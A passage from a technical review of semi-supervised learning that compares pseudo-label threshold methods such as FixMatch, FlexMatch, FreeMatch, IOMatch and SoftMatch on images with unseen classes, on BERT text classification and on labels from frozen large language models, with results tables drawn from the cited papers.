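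Agreement between crops raised the detector's AUROC from 75.8% to 96.8% on CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class. Saito and colleagues used the six animal classes as known and the four vehicle classes as unseen. With 100 labels per class, the error on animals was 30.5% for training on the labeled data alone, 29.8% for FixMatch, 13.7% for Yu and colleagues' method and 7.1% for OpenMatch.

That FixMatch baseline looks weak. In *IOMatch*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2023) ran FixMatch on the same split with only 25 labels per class and got an error of 7.06%, as good as OpenMatch's result with four times the labels. In their runs, OpenMatch's error was 33.73% with 25 labels per class. With four labels per class, it was 56.37%, compared with 18.42% for FixMatch. Li and colleagues explain that a detector trained on so few labels rejects many images of known classes. The classifier then never trains on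 those images, so the detector's mistakes are unlikely to be corrected.

A third approach, DS3L, weights unlabeled images by how they affect the classifier's performance on labeled ones (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*). A small weighting function assigns the weights. At every step, the algorithm updates the classifier on the labeled and weighted unlabeled images, computes the new classifier's loss on labeled images, and adjusts the weighting function to reduce that loss. If treating horses as dogs makes the classifier worse on the labeled dogs, the horses' weights fall. The extra calculations roughly triple the training time.

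Guo and colleagues tested DS3L on CIFAR and on handwritten digits, where they used ten labels for each of six digits and 30,000 unlabeled images. They report that existing methods did no better than training on the labels alone once 40% of the unlabeled images came from unseen classes, while DS3L still beat labels-only training above 60%. Because the total number of unlabeled digit images was fixed, adding images from unseen classes also meant removing images from the six labeled classes.

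DS3L's safety theorem guarantees only that its loss on the labeled training images is never higher than that of labels-only training. The labels-only model is, by definition, the one that minimizes this loss, so DS3L can at best equal it. The guarantee doesn't cover new images, and a network can fit a few dozen labeled images while misclassifying most others. In Li and colleagues' runs with four labels per class, DS3L was 39.09% accurate on the six animal classes, compared with 81.58% for FixMatch.

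### Training with an "unseen" class

IOMatch keeps the unfamiliar images and gives them a class of their own. It combines a softmax classifier with yes-or-no detectors. If p(k) is the softmax probability of known class k and o(k) is the detector's probability that the image really belongs to it, the new label gives

known class k: p(k) · o(k)

unseen: Σₖ p(k) · (1 − o(k))

Suppose the horse has softmax probabilities of 0.98 for dog and 0.02 for cat, and the detectors give 0.12 and 0.01. The label is 0.12 for dog, almost 0 for cat and 0.88 for "unseen". A second classifier, with one output for each known class and one for "unseen", trains on these soft labels when their largest value is above 0.5. The main classifier trains only on images with confidence above 0.95 and an "unseen" probability below 0.5. An image of a known class that the detectors wrongly reject still trains the shared network,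 so it can return to the main classifier's training set later.

With four labels per class, IOMatch was 89.68% accurate on the six animal classes, compared with 81.58% for FixMatch. On CIFAR-100 with 50 seen and 50 unseen classes, the accuracies were 56.31% for IOMatch and 48.93% for FixMatch. With 25 labels per class, IOMatch's leads shrank to about one percentage point.

Most of that advantage does not come from handling unseen classes. Li and colleagues also ran the 50-class task with the unseen images removed:

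| Labels per class | Unseen images | FixMatch accuracy (%) | IOMatch accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Included | 43.94 | 56.14 |
| 4 | Removed | 45.64 | 55.94 |
| 25 | Included | 68.92 | 69.84 |
| 25 | Removed | 72.74 | 73.28 |

With four labels per class, IOMatch leads FixMatch by 10.3 points when the unlabeled data contains no images from unseen classes, and by 12.2 points when it does. Most of this lead probably comes from using low-confidence images of known classes, which FixMatch ignores. With 25 labels per class, adding images from unseen classes lowers both methods' scores by more than three points.

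Later methods try to make better use of unfamiliar images. *Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision* (Wallin, Svensson and colleagues, 2023) trains on all of them with tasks that need no class labels, and recognizes the known classes with an energy-based score. Such scores usually depend on the overall size of the model's raw outputs, which softmax discards. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) gives an image from an unseen class the most specific category that still fits, so a horse could be labeled "mammal". With 20 labels per class on iNaturalist19, a collection of wildlife photographs, the method matched its fully supervised counterpart. *SECOS* (2026) picks a name for each new class from a list of candidates. According to the paper, earlier methods only form clusters, and then need a labeled test set to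 match the clusters to classes.

Overconfidence and uneven class sizes remain difficult. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) describes CaliMatch, a 2025 method that calibrates both the classifier and the detector. According to the paper, CaliMatch and its predecessors assume balanced classes and do poorly when the unlabeled data is imbalanced.

### What adaptive thresholds do with unseen classes

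Adaptive thresholds could make the problem worse. If FlexMatch's threshold for dogs has dropped to 0.32, an image of a horse that the model labels "dog" with confidence 0.55 enters training. In FreeMatch, images from unseen classes can also lower the global threshold. If average confidence is 0.95 on known classes and 0.65 on unseen ones, and half the images come from unseen classes, the threshold settles near 0.80 instead of 0.95.

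Yet both methods made their largest gains over FixMatch on STL-10, whose unlabeled part contains unseen classes. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, provide more direct evidence, though not on STL-10. They kept the seen-class images fixed and added a growing share of the available unseen ones. On CIFAR-10, they used five seen classes, five unseen ones and 100 labels. On CIFAR-100 they used 1,000 labels. The table gives accuracy in percent on the seen classes, averaged over three runs:

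| Method | CIFAR-10: none added | Half | All | CIFAR-100: none added | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7 | 66.0 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 51.4 | 36.5 | 44.1 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 70.4 | 63.8 | 44.3 | 37.7 | 31.7 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 63.5 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 35.4 |
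| SoftMatch | 76.4 | 69.7 | 60.7 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 40.8 |
| OpenMatch | 71.3 | 59.5 | 47.3 | 36.7 | 30.9 | 29.2 |

He and colleagues stress that unseen classes do not always do harm, but every threshold rule modeled on FixMatch lost accuracy in their tests. They attribute FixMatch's sensitivity to its fixed threshold, but on CIFAR-10 FreeMatch, which uses an adaptive threshold, lost 32 points and FixMatch lost 25. FixMatch also did slightly worse than labels-only training before any images from unseen classes were added, so its implementation or settings were probably poor. The declines of the adaptive rules are more informative because those rules worked well at the start.

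Li and colleagues' runs rank the methods differently. These are accuracies with four labels per class:

| Data | Seen / unseen classes | FixMatch (%) | FlexMatch (%) | FreeMatch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 81.58 ± 6.63 | 73.34 ± 4.42 | 79.26 ± 4.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 / 80 | 46.27 ± 0.64 | 37.93 ± 4.49 | 45.18 ± 8.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 / 50 | 48.93 ± 5.05 | 44.10 ± 1.88 | 50.26 ± 1.92 |
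| CIFAR-100 | 80 / 20 | 43.06 ± 1.21 | 43.44 ± 2.40 | 47.34 ± 0.57 |

On CIFAR-100, the adaptive rules do better relative to FixMatch as the share of unseen classes falls. We would expect this if low thresholds let images from unseen classes into training. However, the number of seen classes rises at the same time, and class-wise thresholds may help more with 80 classes than with 20. Li and colleagues also report results from each run's best checkpoint, which may not show harm that occurs late in training.

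The STL-10 gains are therefore poor evidence that adaptive thresholds work well with unseen classes. Nobody can compare these gains with results on a version of STL-10 without unseen classes, because the unlabeled images have no labels to sort them by. FreeMatch's lead over FixMatch also nearly disappears with 1,000 labels, although the unlabeled images are the same. The gains more likely arise because adaptive thresholds reduce FixMatch's confusion between known classes by enough to outweigh any harm from the extra images of unseen classes.

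The kind of unseen image also affects accuracy. When He and colleagues replaced the unseen CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits, most methods did worse. FlexMatch's accuracy fell from a range of 64–68% to 59–62%, depending on the class added. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, Yu and colleagues likewise found random noise more harmful than photographs, and their filter removed all the noise. The most damaging images may thus be the easiest to detect. Saito and colleagues warn that unseen classes resembling the known ones are hard for any method to detect.

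### Auditing an unlabeled set

An audit can start with a random sample of 100 to 300 unlabeled images, labeled by hand with "none of these" as an extra option. If 30 of 100 images fall outside the known classes, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. If none of the 100 do, the true share could still be about 3%. The sample should come from the whole pool, since files from one source or date may contain far fewer of these images than the rest.

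Clustering makes rare groups easier to find. *Rethinking Safe Semi-Supervised Learning* reports that images from unseen classes tend to cluster in a network's feature space, so looking at a few images from each cluster can reveal screenshots, blank scans or an extra species that a small random sample would miss. Statistical methods can avoid some of the hand labeling, but they rely on assumptions. For example, *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) assumes that each known class looks the same in the labeled and unlabeled data, which is false if the labeled cats are studio portraits and the unlabeled ones are phone snapshots.

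The next check is to run a labels-only model on the hand-labeled sample and count what passes at several thresholds. Suppose the sample has 70 known and 30 unseen images:

| Threshold | Known images accepted | Unseen images accepted | Unseen share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 35 | 3 | 8% |
| 0.50 | 65 | 24 | 27% |

When the unlabeled data contains unseen classes, lowering the thresholds would be risky, and FlexMatch or FreeMatch would need a high floor. If images from unseen classes make up about the same share of the accepted images at a strict threshold as at a lower one, the strict threshold offers no protection and the images need a separate filter. It also helps to record which known classes the model assigns to these images. If it labels most horses, an unseen class, as dogs, the count of confident dog predictions rises, and FlexMatch may then lower the threshold for cats.

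If only a few percent of the unlabeled images belong to unseen classes, plain FixMatch is a sensible first choice, because an automatic filter may remove more good images than bad ones. If there are many such images and they are obviously different from the known classes, deleting them by file type, source or cluster is simpler than training a detector. Detectors become more attractive with around 100 labels per class, but with only four, IOMatch has better evidence behind it. If the classifier will also be given images of horses in use, the test set needs to include them.

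## Thresholds when fine-tuning pretrained language models

Semi-supervised text classification usually starts from a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has learned patterns of language by predicting hidden words. Fine-tuning adds a small classification layer and trains the whole model on the labeled examples. Because of the pretraining, the first pseudo-labels are fairly good. In the USB benchmark, BERT classified 79% of movie reviews correctly after training on only 20 labeled reviews.

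Text is harder than photographs to alter without changing the label. For example, deleting "not" from "not worth watching" reverses the label. Many methods use back-translation, which requires a translation system to translate a text into another language and back, usually producing a paraphrase. Simpler options are to replace words, add typing errors, or leave the text unchanged and use dropout to vary the model's output.

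Confidence can also rise quickly during fine-tuning. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) tracked Llama3-8B as it learned to answer science questions. When the training data was mostly familiar to the model, accuracy leveled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. With unfamiliar data, accuracy and confidence rose together. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found across several models that later training added little accuracy and a lot of calibration error. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that calibration could change considerably after a single epoch. A threshold that filters well at one checkpoint may therefore accept nearly everything at the next.

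### Image threshold rules applied to BERT

Chen, Tao and colleagues tested SoftMatch, which gives less weight to labels of below-average confidence, by fine-tuning BERT for about 262,000 steps. Each step used 16 labeled and 16 unlabeled texts, and the threshold rules kept their settings from the image experiments. AG News has four news topics, while the Amazon and Yelp reviews have one to five stars. These are the error rates in percent over three runs:

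| Data and labels | UDA | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 40 | 16.83 ± 1.68 | 17.10 ± 3.13 | 15.49 ± 1.97 | 12.68 ± 0.23 |
| AG News, 200 | 14.34 ± 1.9 | 11.24 ± 1.43 | 10.95 ± 0.56 | 10.41 ± 0.13 |
| Amazon, 1,000 | 50.29 ± 4.6 | 42.70 ± 0.53 | 42.34 ± 0.62 | 42.14 ± 0.92 |
| Yelp, 1,000 | 47.49 ± 6.83 | 39.56 ± 0.7 | 39.01 ± 0.17 | 39.31 ± 0.45 |

SoftMatch clearly leads only on AG News with 40 labels, where its results also vary much less between runs. On the Amazon and Yelp reviews, FixMatch, FlexMatch and SoftMatch are within 0.6 points of each other.

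The comparison has no labels-only baseline, but Wang, Chen and colleagues include one in USB. They also used BERT, and chose each checkpoint on separate validation data. Their error rates in percent are:

| Data and labels | Labels only | Pseudo-labeling | FixMatch | Dash | FlexMatch | AdaMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 20 | 20.63 | 26.38 | 8.20 | 8.93 | 7.35 | 9.62 |
| IMDB, 100 | 13.47 | 21.38 | 7.36 | 7.97 | 7.80 | 7.81 |
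| AG News, 40 | 15.01 | 23.86 | 22.80 | 19.30 | 16.90 | 12.92 |
| AG News, 200 | 13.00 | 12.29 | 11.43 | 11.20 | 11.43 | 11.03 |
| Amazon, 250 | 51.74 | 53.00 | 47.85 | 47.79 | 45.75 | 46.75 |
| Amazon, 1,000 | 47.34 | 46.49 | 43.73 | 43.52 | 43.14 | 43.50 |
| Yahoo, 500 | 37.10 | 38.60 | 34.15 | 35.10 | 35.81 | 32.97 |
| Yahoo, 2,000 | 33.56 | 33.44 | 30.76 | 30.51 | 31.42 | 30.82 |
| Yelp, 250 | 50.27 | 55.70 | 50.34 | 47.99 | 46.37 | 48.16 |
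| Yelp, 1,000 | 46.96 | 47.72 | 41.99 | 41.59 | 40.86 | 41.71 |
| Average | 32.91 | 35.89 | 29.86 | 29.39 | 28.68 | 28.53 |

With 40 labels on AG News, training on the labeled text alone gave an error of 15.01%, lower than FixMatch or FlexMatch in either set of experiments. SoftMatch improved on FixMatch by a large margin in that setting, but if the two sets of runs are comparable, it improved on training without unlabeled text by only about 2.3 points.

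Plain pseudo-labeling, which has no threshold in USB, did worse than labels-only training in seven of the ten settings. FlexMatch's average error is 1.2 points lower than FixMatch's, but half of that difference comes from AG News with 40 labels, where both methods' error rates varied by more than five points between runs. The gains from unlabeled text are largest on IMDB, a set of movie reviews with only two classes.

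### Selecting texts by disagreement

Mukherjee and Awadallah (2020), in *Uncertainty-aware Self-training for Text Classification with Few Labels*, use dropout to find out how stable each prediction is. Their method works in rounds:

1. Continue BERT's pretraining on the unlabeled texts, then fine-tune it on the labeled ones.
2. Draw 16,384 unlabeled texts at random and run each through the model 30 times with dropout.
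3. Measure how much the 30 predictions for each text disagree.
4. Select 4,096 texts, about equally many from each predicted class, favoring those with little disagreement.
5. Label each selected text by majority vote and train the model on these labels.
6. Repeat from step 2 for up to 25 rounds, using a validation set to decide when to stop.

The disagreement score, known as BALD, is

B = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

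where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy. Suppose two reviews both have an average probability of 0.60 for "positive". For the first, every pass gives 0.60, so B is 0. For the second, half the passes give 0.99 and half give 0.21, so B is 0.39. A confidence threshold would treat the two reviews alike, but this method favors the first. However, a low score doesn't mean that the label is probably right. If the model is calibrated, "positive" has a 40% chance of being wrong for the first review.

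The chance of selecting a text is proportional to 1 − B. With two classes and natural logarithms, B can't exceed 0.69, so even the most disputed text has almost a third of the chance of an undisputed one. The rule therefore mildly favors undisputed texts without excluding any. With three or more classes, B can exceed 1, so an implementation has to prevent negative probabilities.

The method also gives more weight in the loss to labels whose predictions vary little across the passes. With 30 labels per class for training and another 30 for validation, the accuracies in percent were:

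| Data | Labels only | UDA | Plain self-training | Uncertainty-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short movie reviews) | 69.79 | 83.58 | 84.81 | 88.19 |
| IMDB (full movie reviews) | 73.03 | 89.30 | 78.97 | 89.21 |
| Electronics reviews | 82.92 | 89.64 | 89.92 | 91.27 |
| AG News | 80.74 | 85.92 | 84.62 | 87.74 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 97.77 | 96.88 | 98.39 | 98.57 |
| Average | 80.85 | 89.06 | 87.34 | 91.00 |

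Plain self-training selects texts at random, so the 3.66-point average gain over it doesn't show that selecting them by disagreement works better than using a confidence threshold. More than half of the gain comes from IMDB, where plain self-training's results varied by 8.5 points between runs.

Favoring the texts with the *most* disagreement still averaged 90.02%, well above plain self-training, so much of the benefit must come from the parts that both versions share. Selecting texts without regard to class lowered the average from 91.00% to 89.78%, and removing the variance weights lowered it to 89.96%.

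### Continued pretraining on the same text

Unlabeled text can also help without pseudo-labels. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden words in the task's texts before it is fine-tuned on the labeled examples. This teaches it the vocabulary and style of the texts without reinforcing wrong class labels.

Shi, Tonolini and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*, compared this approach with five self-training methods. They used RoBERTa and back-translation, and averaged five runs. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, multiplied by 100:

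| Data and labels | Labels only | Continued pretraining | FixMatch | FlexMatch | AdaMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 20 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| SST-2, 40 | 74.7 | 82.6 | 37.3 | 40.6 | 42.6 |
| SST-2, 100 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 66.4 | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| AG News, 40 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 75.6 | 80.6 | 82.7 |
| Amazon, 250 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 55.9 | 54.9 | 55.5 |
| Yahoo, 500 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |

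The threshold rules succeeded on IMDB but failed on SST-2, although both tasks involve classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. A classifier that gives every review the same label scores about 33 on balanced data, so the scores near 40 on SST-2 suggest that many runs ended up predicting almost entirely one class.

Self-training also needed more unlabeled text than continued pretraining. On the Yahoo questions with 500 labels, self-training needed about 20,000 unlabeled texts just to match training on the labels alone, whereas continued pretraining helped with 1,000. The amount self-training needed grew with the number of labels. On the Amazon reviews, it took about 5,000 unlabeled texts to beat training on 100 labels alone, and about 100,000 to beat training on 10,000 labels.

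When labels are extremely scarce, adding unlabeled text can make self-training worse. With four labeled IMDB reviews, FlexMatch's score fell from 57.3 with 10 unlabeled reviews to 33.4 with 500. Unlabeled text from a different source also hurt FlexMatch. With 100 SST-2 labels, replacing the unlabeled SST-2 texts with IMDB reviews lowered its score from 83.0 to 46.7, but raised the score of continued pretraining from 85.4 to 88.5.

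The two approaches can be used together. Mukherjee and Awadallah gave all their models the same pretraining, so their ten-point gain is in addition to any gain from pretraining. *Task-adaptive Pre-training and Self-training are Complementary for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) also argues for combining them.

*A Comparative Study of Pre-training and Self-training* (Wang, Lin and Lin, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion after testing combinations of pretraining, fine-tuning and self-training on six data sets. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning was best on all six, and adding self-training lowered accuracy. On SNLI, a data set for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 53.4%.

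The likely reason is that each round, as in Curriculum Labeling, trains a new student from scratch, which seems to discard the pretrained weights. The 53.4% is close to the 52.7% that a model without pretraining reached on the labeled data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about self-training in which each new student starts from the pretrained model, which is the sensible way to restart a language model.

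### Labels from large language models

A large language model can label text from a prompt, with no fine-tuning. Three common measures of its confidence are the probability of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), the agreement between repeated answers, and a confidence score that the model outputs when prompted for one.

**Token probabilities.** *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) has the model answer with a class number and uses the probability of the first token as the confidence score. If no class reaches the threshold, the text goes to a human annotator. Letting the model reason before answering gave worse labels. *AutoMalDesc* (2025), which labels computer scripts as malicious or harmless, uses a threshold of 0.90. Most probabilities were close to 1, so this threshold kept at least 86% of the labels, while stricter ones removed up to about 35%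 of the samples.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, tested whether such probabilities identify bad labels. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to label texts and trained RoBERTa on the result. They then ranked the labels by entropy and replaced the most uncertain ones with human labels. In a second test, they prompted the model several times with different examples and replaced the labels that changed. RoBERTa's accuracies in percent were:

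| Data | Human labels | Model labels | Uncertain labels replaced | Changing labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 93.84 | 92.95 | 93.28 | 93.46 |
| Product categories | 96.26 | 92.74 | 91.79 | 95.14 |
| Political manifestos | 83.56 | 71.51 | 71.06 | 81.58 |
| Toxic posts | 91.13 | 83.89 | 81.56 | 89.17 |

Replacing the uncertain labels with human labels helped only on the movie reviews, while replacing the labels that changed recovered most of the lost accuracy on the other three datasets. The two tests may have used different numbers of human labels, so comparing their results doesn't reliably show which signal is better.

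Agreement among a model's repeated answers is also an imperfect guide to correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the two in 12 combinations of model and test. The correlation was always positive but never above 0.6, so accepting all answers with high agreement would still include many wrong ones. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found agreement more useful for filtering than for voting. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed improved it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left about 40% of the questions unanswered.

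Training on the majority answer can reinforce mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that a model trained this way can improve at first and then collapse. Some newer methods filter out answers with weak agreement. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) also discards questions on which the model's answers agree strongly, because a model learns little from problems it can already solve. FixMatch makes confident examples useful by training on heavily altered copies of them, but there is no obvious equivalent for reasoning problems.

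**Stated confidence.** *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses a second prompt to request a single number between 0 and 1 for how likely the first answer is. Small models may give nearly the same number every time. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B stated the highest possible confidence for about 98% of its answers. After it was trained to predict the agreement between ten of its own answers, its AUROC for separating right and wrong answers rose from 55% to 77%. However, it then nearly always stated either 5% or 95%, and only 77% of its answers at 95% were correct, so almost one in four answers accepted at a threshold of 0.95 would be wrong.

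Stated confidence may work better as a soft label. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) trained BERT on soft labels made from GPT-5-nano's stated confidence, and BERT was better calibrated on average than GPT-5-nano. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* trains two small classifiers on a large model's labels but does not use that model's confidence. Instead, it weights each text by how confidently and consistently the two classifiers have predicted its label during training.

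Researchers can also use a few human labels to train a separate model that checks pseudo-labels. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen2.5 model attempt 200 math problems with known answers, then trained a copy of it to judge whether a solution was correct. The original model attempted another 100,000 problems without known answers. Of the 34,731 solutions the judge accepted, the researchers kept roughly the tenth with the lowest entropy.

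| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2 |
| 200 labeled problems | 26.6 |
| Those plus all 100,000 solutions | 25.6 |
| Those plus the 34,731 accepted solutions | 27.4 |
| Those plus the 2,911 with the lowest entropy | 30.1 |
| 3,000 labeled problems | 30.6 |

Training on the labels that passed the strict filter nearly matched training on 15 times as many labels. The test set has only 500 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points. Kato and colleagues used another 500 labeled problems for validation, including to choose the 10% cutoff.

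Entropy filtered well, while the probability of the final token hardly filtered at all. This is surprising for a judge that answers only "true" or "false", because with two options entropy and probability rank the answers identically. Entropy was computed over the model's whole vocabulary, so probability on other words may explain the difference.

### Choosing a rule for two classes

With two classes, the predicted class's confidence can't fall below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts every pseudo-label. *SemiScope* (2026), which classifies security data, therefore searches for a threshold between 0.5 and 0.99.

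A threshold of 0.95 is also easier to reach with two classes than with ten. With two classes, the top class's raw score must exceed the other's by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. With ten classes and the remaining 0.05 spread evenly over the other nine, the gap must be 5.1. A threshold of 0.994 would require the same gap with two classes.

With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a threshold below 0.5 accepts every prediction. FlexMatch and FreeMatch can lower a class's threshold that far, so on two-class tasks both need a floor well above 0.5, such as 0.8.

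Suppose someone has 20,000 product reviews, 100 of them labeled, and wants to separate complaints from praise. The first step is to continue pretraining on all the reviews and fine-tune on the labels, which gives the baseline to beat. The five-way split suggested earlier for checking negative labels then gives a held-out prediction for every labeled review. The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Wrong among accepted |
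|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 0.80 | 85 | 7 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 70 | 4 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 would add 15 reviews, three of them with wrong labels. Since 70% of the reviews already pass at 0.95, the extra reviews are not worth the added errors, and 0.95 is a reasonable starting threshold. The evidence is weak, because four wrong labels in 70 are compatible with a true error rate of 2% to 14%.

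After the first round, accepting the most confident 70% of predictions in each class is safer than keeping the threshold at 0.95, because confidence may rise without any gain in accuracy. Each round should start again from the pretrained weights. Training should stop if the classes are known to be about equal in size but one receives 80% of the accepted labels, because the model may be heading for the kind of collapse seen on SST-2.

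If people can label some of the rejected reviews, the method in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) can set the cutoff. It uses a small number of expert labels to estimate a threshold on the model's uncertainty, and every text above that threshold goes to an expert. With high probability, the error rate over the whole data set then stays below a chosen limit. Expert labels count as correct in this rate, so the error rate among the model's own labels can be higher. If experts label 30% of the reviews and the limit is 5%, up to about 7% of the model's labels may be wrong.

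## What adaptive thresholds do when the labeler never changes

A large language model prompted to label texts is usually frozen. It labels each text once, and another model trains on the stored labels. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) also uses a fixed teacher and a separate student. But most threshold rules assume that the labeler and the student are the same model, or nearly so.

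When a model labels its own training data, an example rejected early on may get a better label later. The model's rising confidence is also some evidence of learning, so a rule can use it to set the threshold. Wang and colleagues designed FreeMatch on this basis, arguing that thresholds should reflect the model's learning status and that a well-calibrated model's confidence can be used to estimate that status. With a frozen labeler, a rejected example never gets a better label, and the labeler's confidence contains no information about the student's progress.

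According to *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023), recent methods build the teacher from the student because a fixed teacher cannot correct itself. Building the teacher this way introduces confirmation bias.

### Putting constant confidence into each rule

If the labeler never changes, a fixed threshold selects the same examples throughout training. FixMatch ended up using 98% of the CIFAR-10 images at τ = 0.95 because its model had become confident about them. If the underconfident classifier from the two-class model were frozen, the threshold would accept the same 26 of 1,000 photographs from start to finish.

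FreeMatch's global threshold starts at 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and moves toward the average confidence. If the labeler's mean confidence is always m and the decay is λ, the threshold after t steps is

τ = m − (m − 1/C) · λᵗ

This ignores small differences between batches. The table uses ten classes, a mean confidence of 0.85 and a decay of 0.999. For SoftMatch, it also uses a standard deviation of 0.10 for the labeler's confidence and leaves out uniform alignment.

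| Steps | FreeMatch's global threshold | SoftMatch's weight at confidence 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.845 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.14 |

An image with confidence 0.75 gets full weight for about 2,000 steps. FreeMatch's global threshold then excludes it permanently, while SoftMatch reduces its weight to 0.14 and keeps it there. The timing and the weights don't depend on how much the student has learned.

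In a run of a million steps, this drift takes up about 1% of training. Fine-tuning a language model may take only a few thousand steps, so the choice of decay matters a great deal. After 5,000 steps, the threshold would be 0.85 with a decay of 0.9 but only 0.40 with 0.9999. It is simpler to compute the labeler's mean confidence before training and use that as a fixed threshold, if the mean is a sensible cutoff.

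FreeMatch's class scaling also stops adapting. If the global threshold settles at 0.85 and the labeler's average probabilities for cat, dog and rabbit are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the class thresholds settle at 0.85, 0.51 and 0.34. The rabbit threshold may be low because the labeler mistakes most rabbits for cats, and it would stay at 0.34 even if the student learned to recognize rabbits.

FlexMatch's counts stop changing once a frozen labeler has processed every image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that a class's threshold can fall as well as rise, because the model may move an image to another class. A frozen labeler never does this, so in the earlier example with counts of 400, 200 and 50, the thresholds would stay at 0.95, 0.32 and 0.06 for the rest of training.

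An underconfident labeler causes a worse problem, because FlexMatch's warm-up may never end. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 images ever pass τ. The denominator then stays at 900, the number of images that haven't passed, so even if all 100 belong to one class, that class's threshold is only 0.06. With ten classes, the highest class probability is always at least 0.1, so FlexMatch would accept every pseudo-label until training ends, although its nominal threshold is 0.95.

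When the labels are fixed, a threshold schedule changes only when and how often the student trains on them. The order may still affect what a network learns, but the labels added late are no more accurate than they were at the start.

Curriculum Labeling serves no purpose when the labels never change. Its last round trains a new network from scratch on every image, so skipping all the earlier rounds would give the same result, apart from random variation.

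### Using the student's confidence

Dash is an exception because it filters by the student's loss on each pseudo-label, so the filter still responds to changes in the student. If the labeler labels a photograph "cat" and the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.20, the loss is 1.61, and Dash drops the photograph once its loss threshold is below 1.61. But this filter tends to keep labels the student already agrees with, so it may remove the ones that would have corrected the student's mistakes.

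*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the strong model's own ability more directly. The strong model estimates the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If that probability is high, it trains on its own label. Otherwise it trains on the weak model's label, smoothed using a graph of related questions.

Replacing weak labels with the student's own brings back confirmation bias. Suppose the student appears to know 400 of 1,000 answers, and the weak labels are right on 320 of those 400. If the student is right on 360, using its labels removes 40 mistakes. If it is right on only 300, using its labels adds 20 mistakes, and the student trains on them as if they were correct. The paper treats it as crucial that the estimate of what the student knows generalizes, since people would apply it to new and harder tasks.

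After several passes through the weak labels, a student may be confident in "cat" only because it has memorized the labeler's mistake. Measuring the student's confidence before it trains on those labels avoids this. Another option is to split the data into parts and score each part with a student trained on the others.

### Correcting for the labeler's average error

Labeled examples allow a repair that needs no confidence at all. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* builds on prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a few true labels to correct estimates made from many predicted ones. In its basic form, with a weight w between 0 and 1, the loss is

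labeled loss with true labels + w · (unlabeled loss with pseudo-labels − labeled loss with pseudo-labels)

If the labeler mislabels 10% of dogs as cats in both the labeled and the unlabeled data, the effects of those mistakes inside the brackets cancel on average. At w = 0, training uses only the true labels. The method adjusts w during training, even though the labeler stays fixed.

The labeled sample limits how precise the correction can be. With 40 labeled photographs and a labeler that is wrong 20% of the time, the correction is based on about eight mistakes. It also assumes that the labeled and unlabeled data come from the same source.

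### Relabeling in rounds

The other way to restore the missing premise is to replace the labeler. Noisy Student, introduced in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), keeps the labeler frozen within each round and changes it between rounds:

1. Train a teacher on the labeled images.
2. Have the teacher label the unlabeled images, without distorting them.
3. Train an equal-sized or larger student on the labeled and pseudo-labeled images together, with strong distortions and with parts of the network randomly switched off.
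4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat from step 2.

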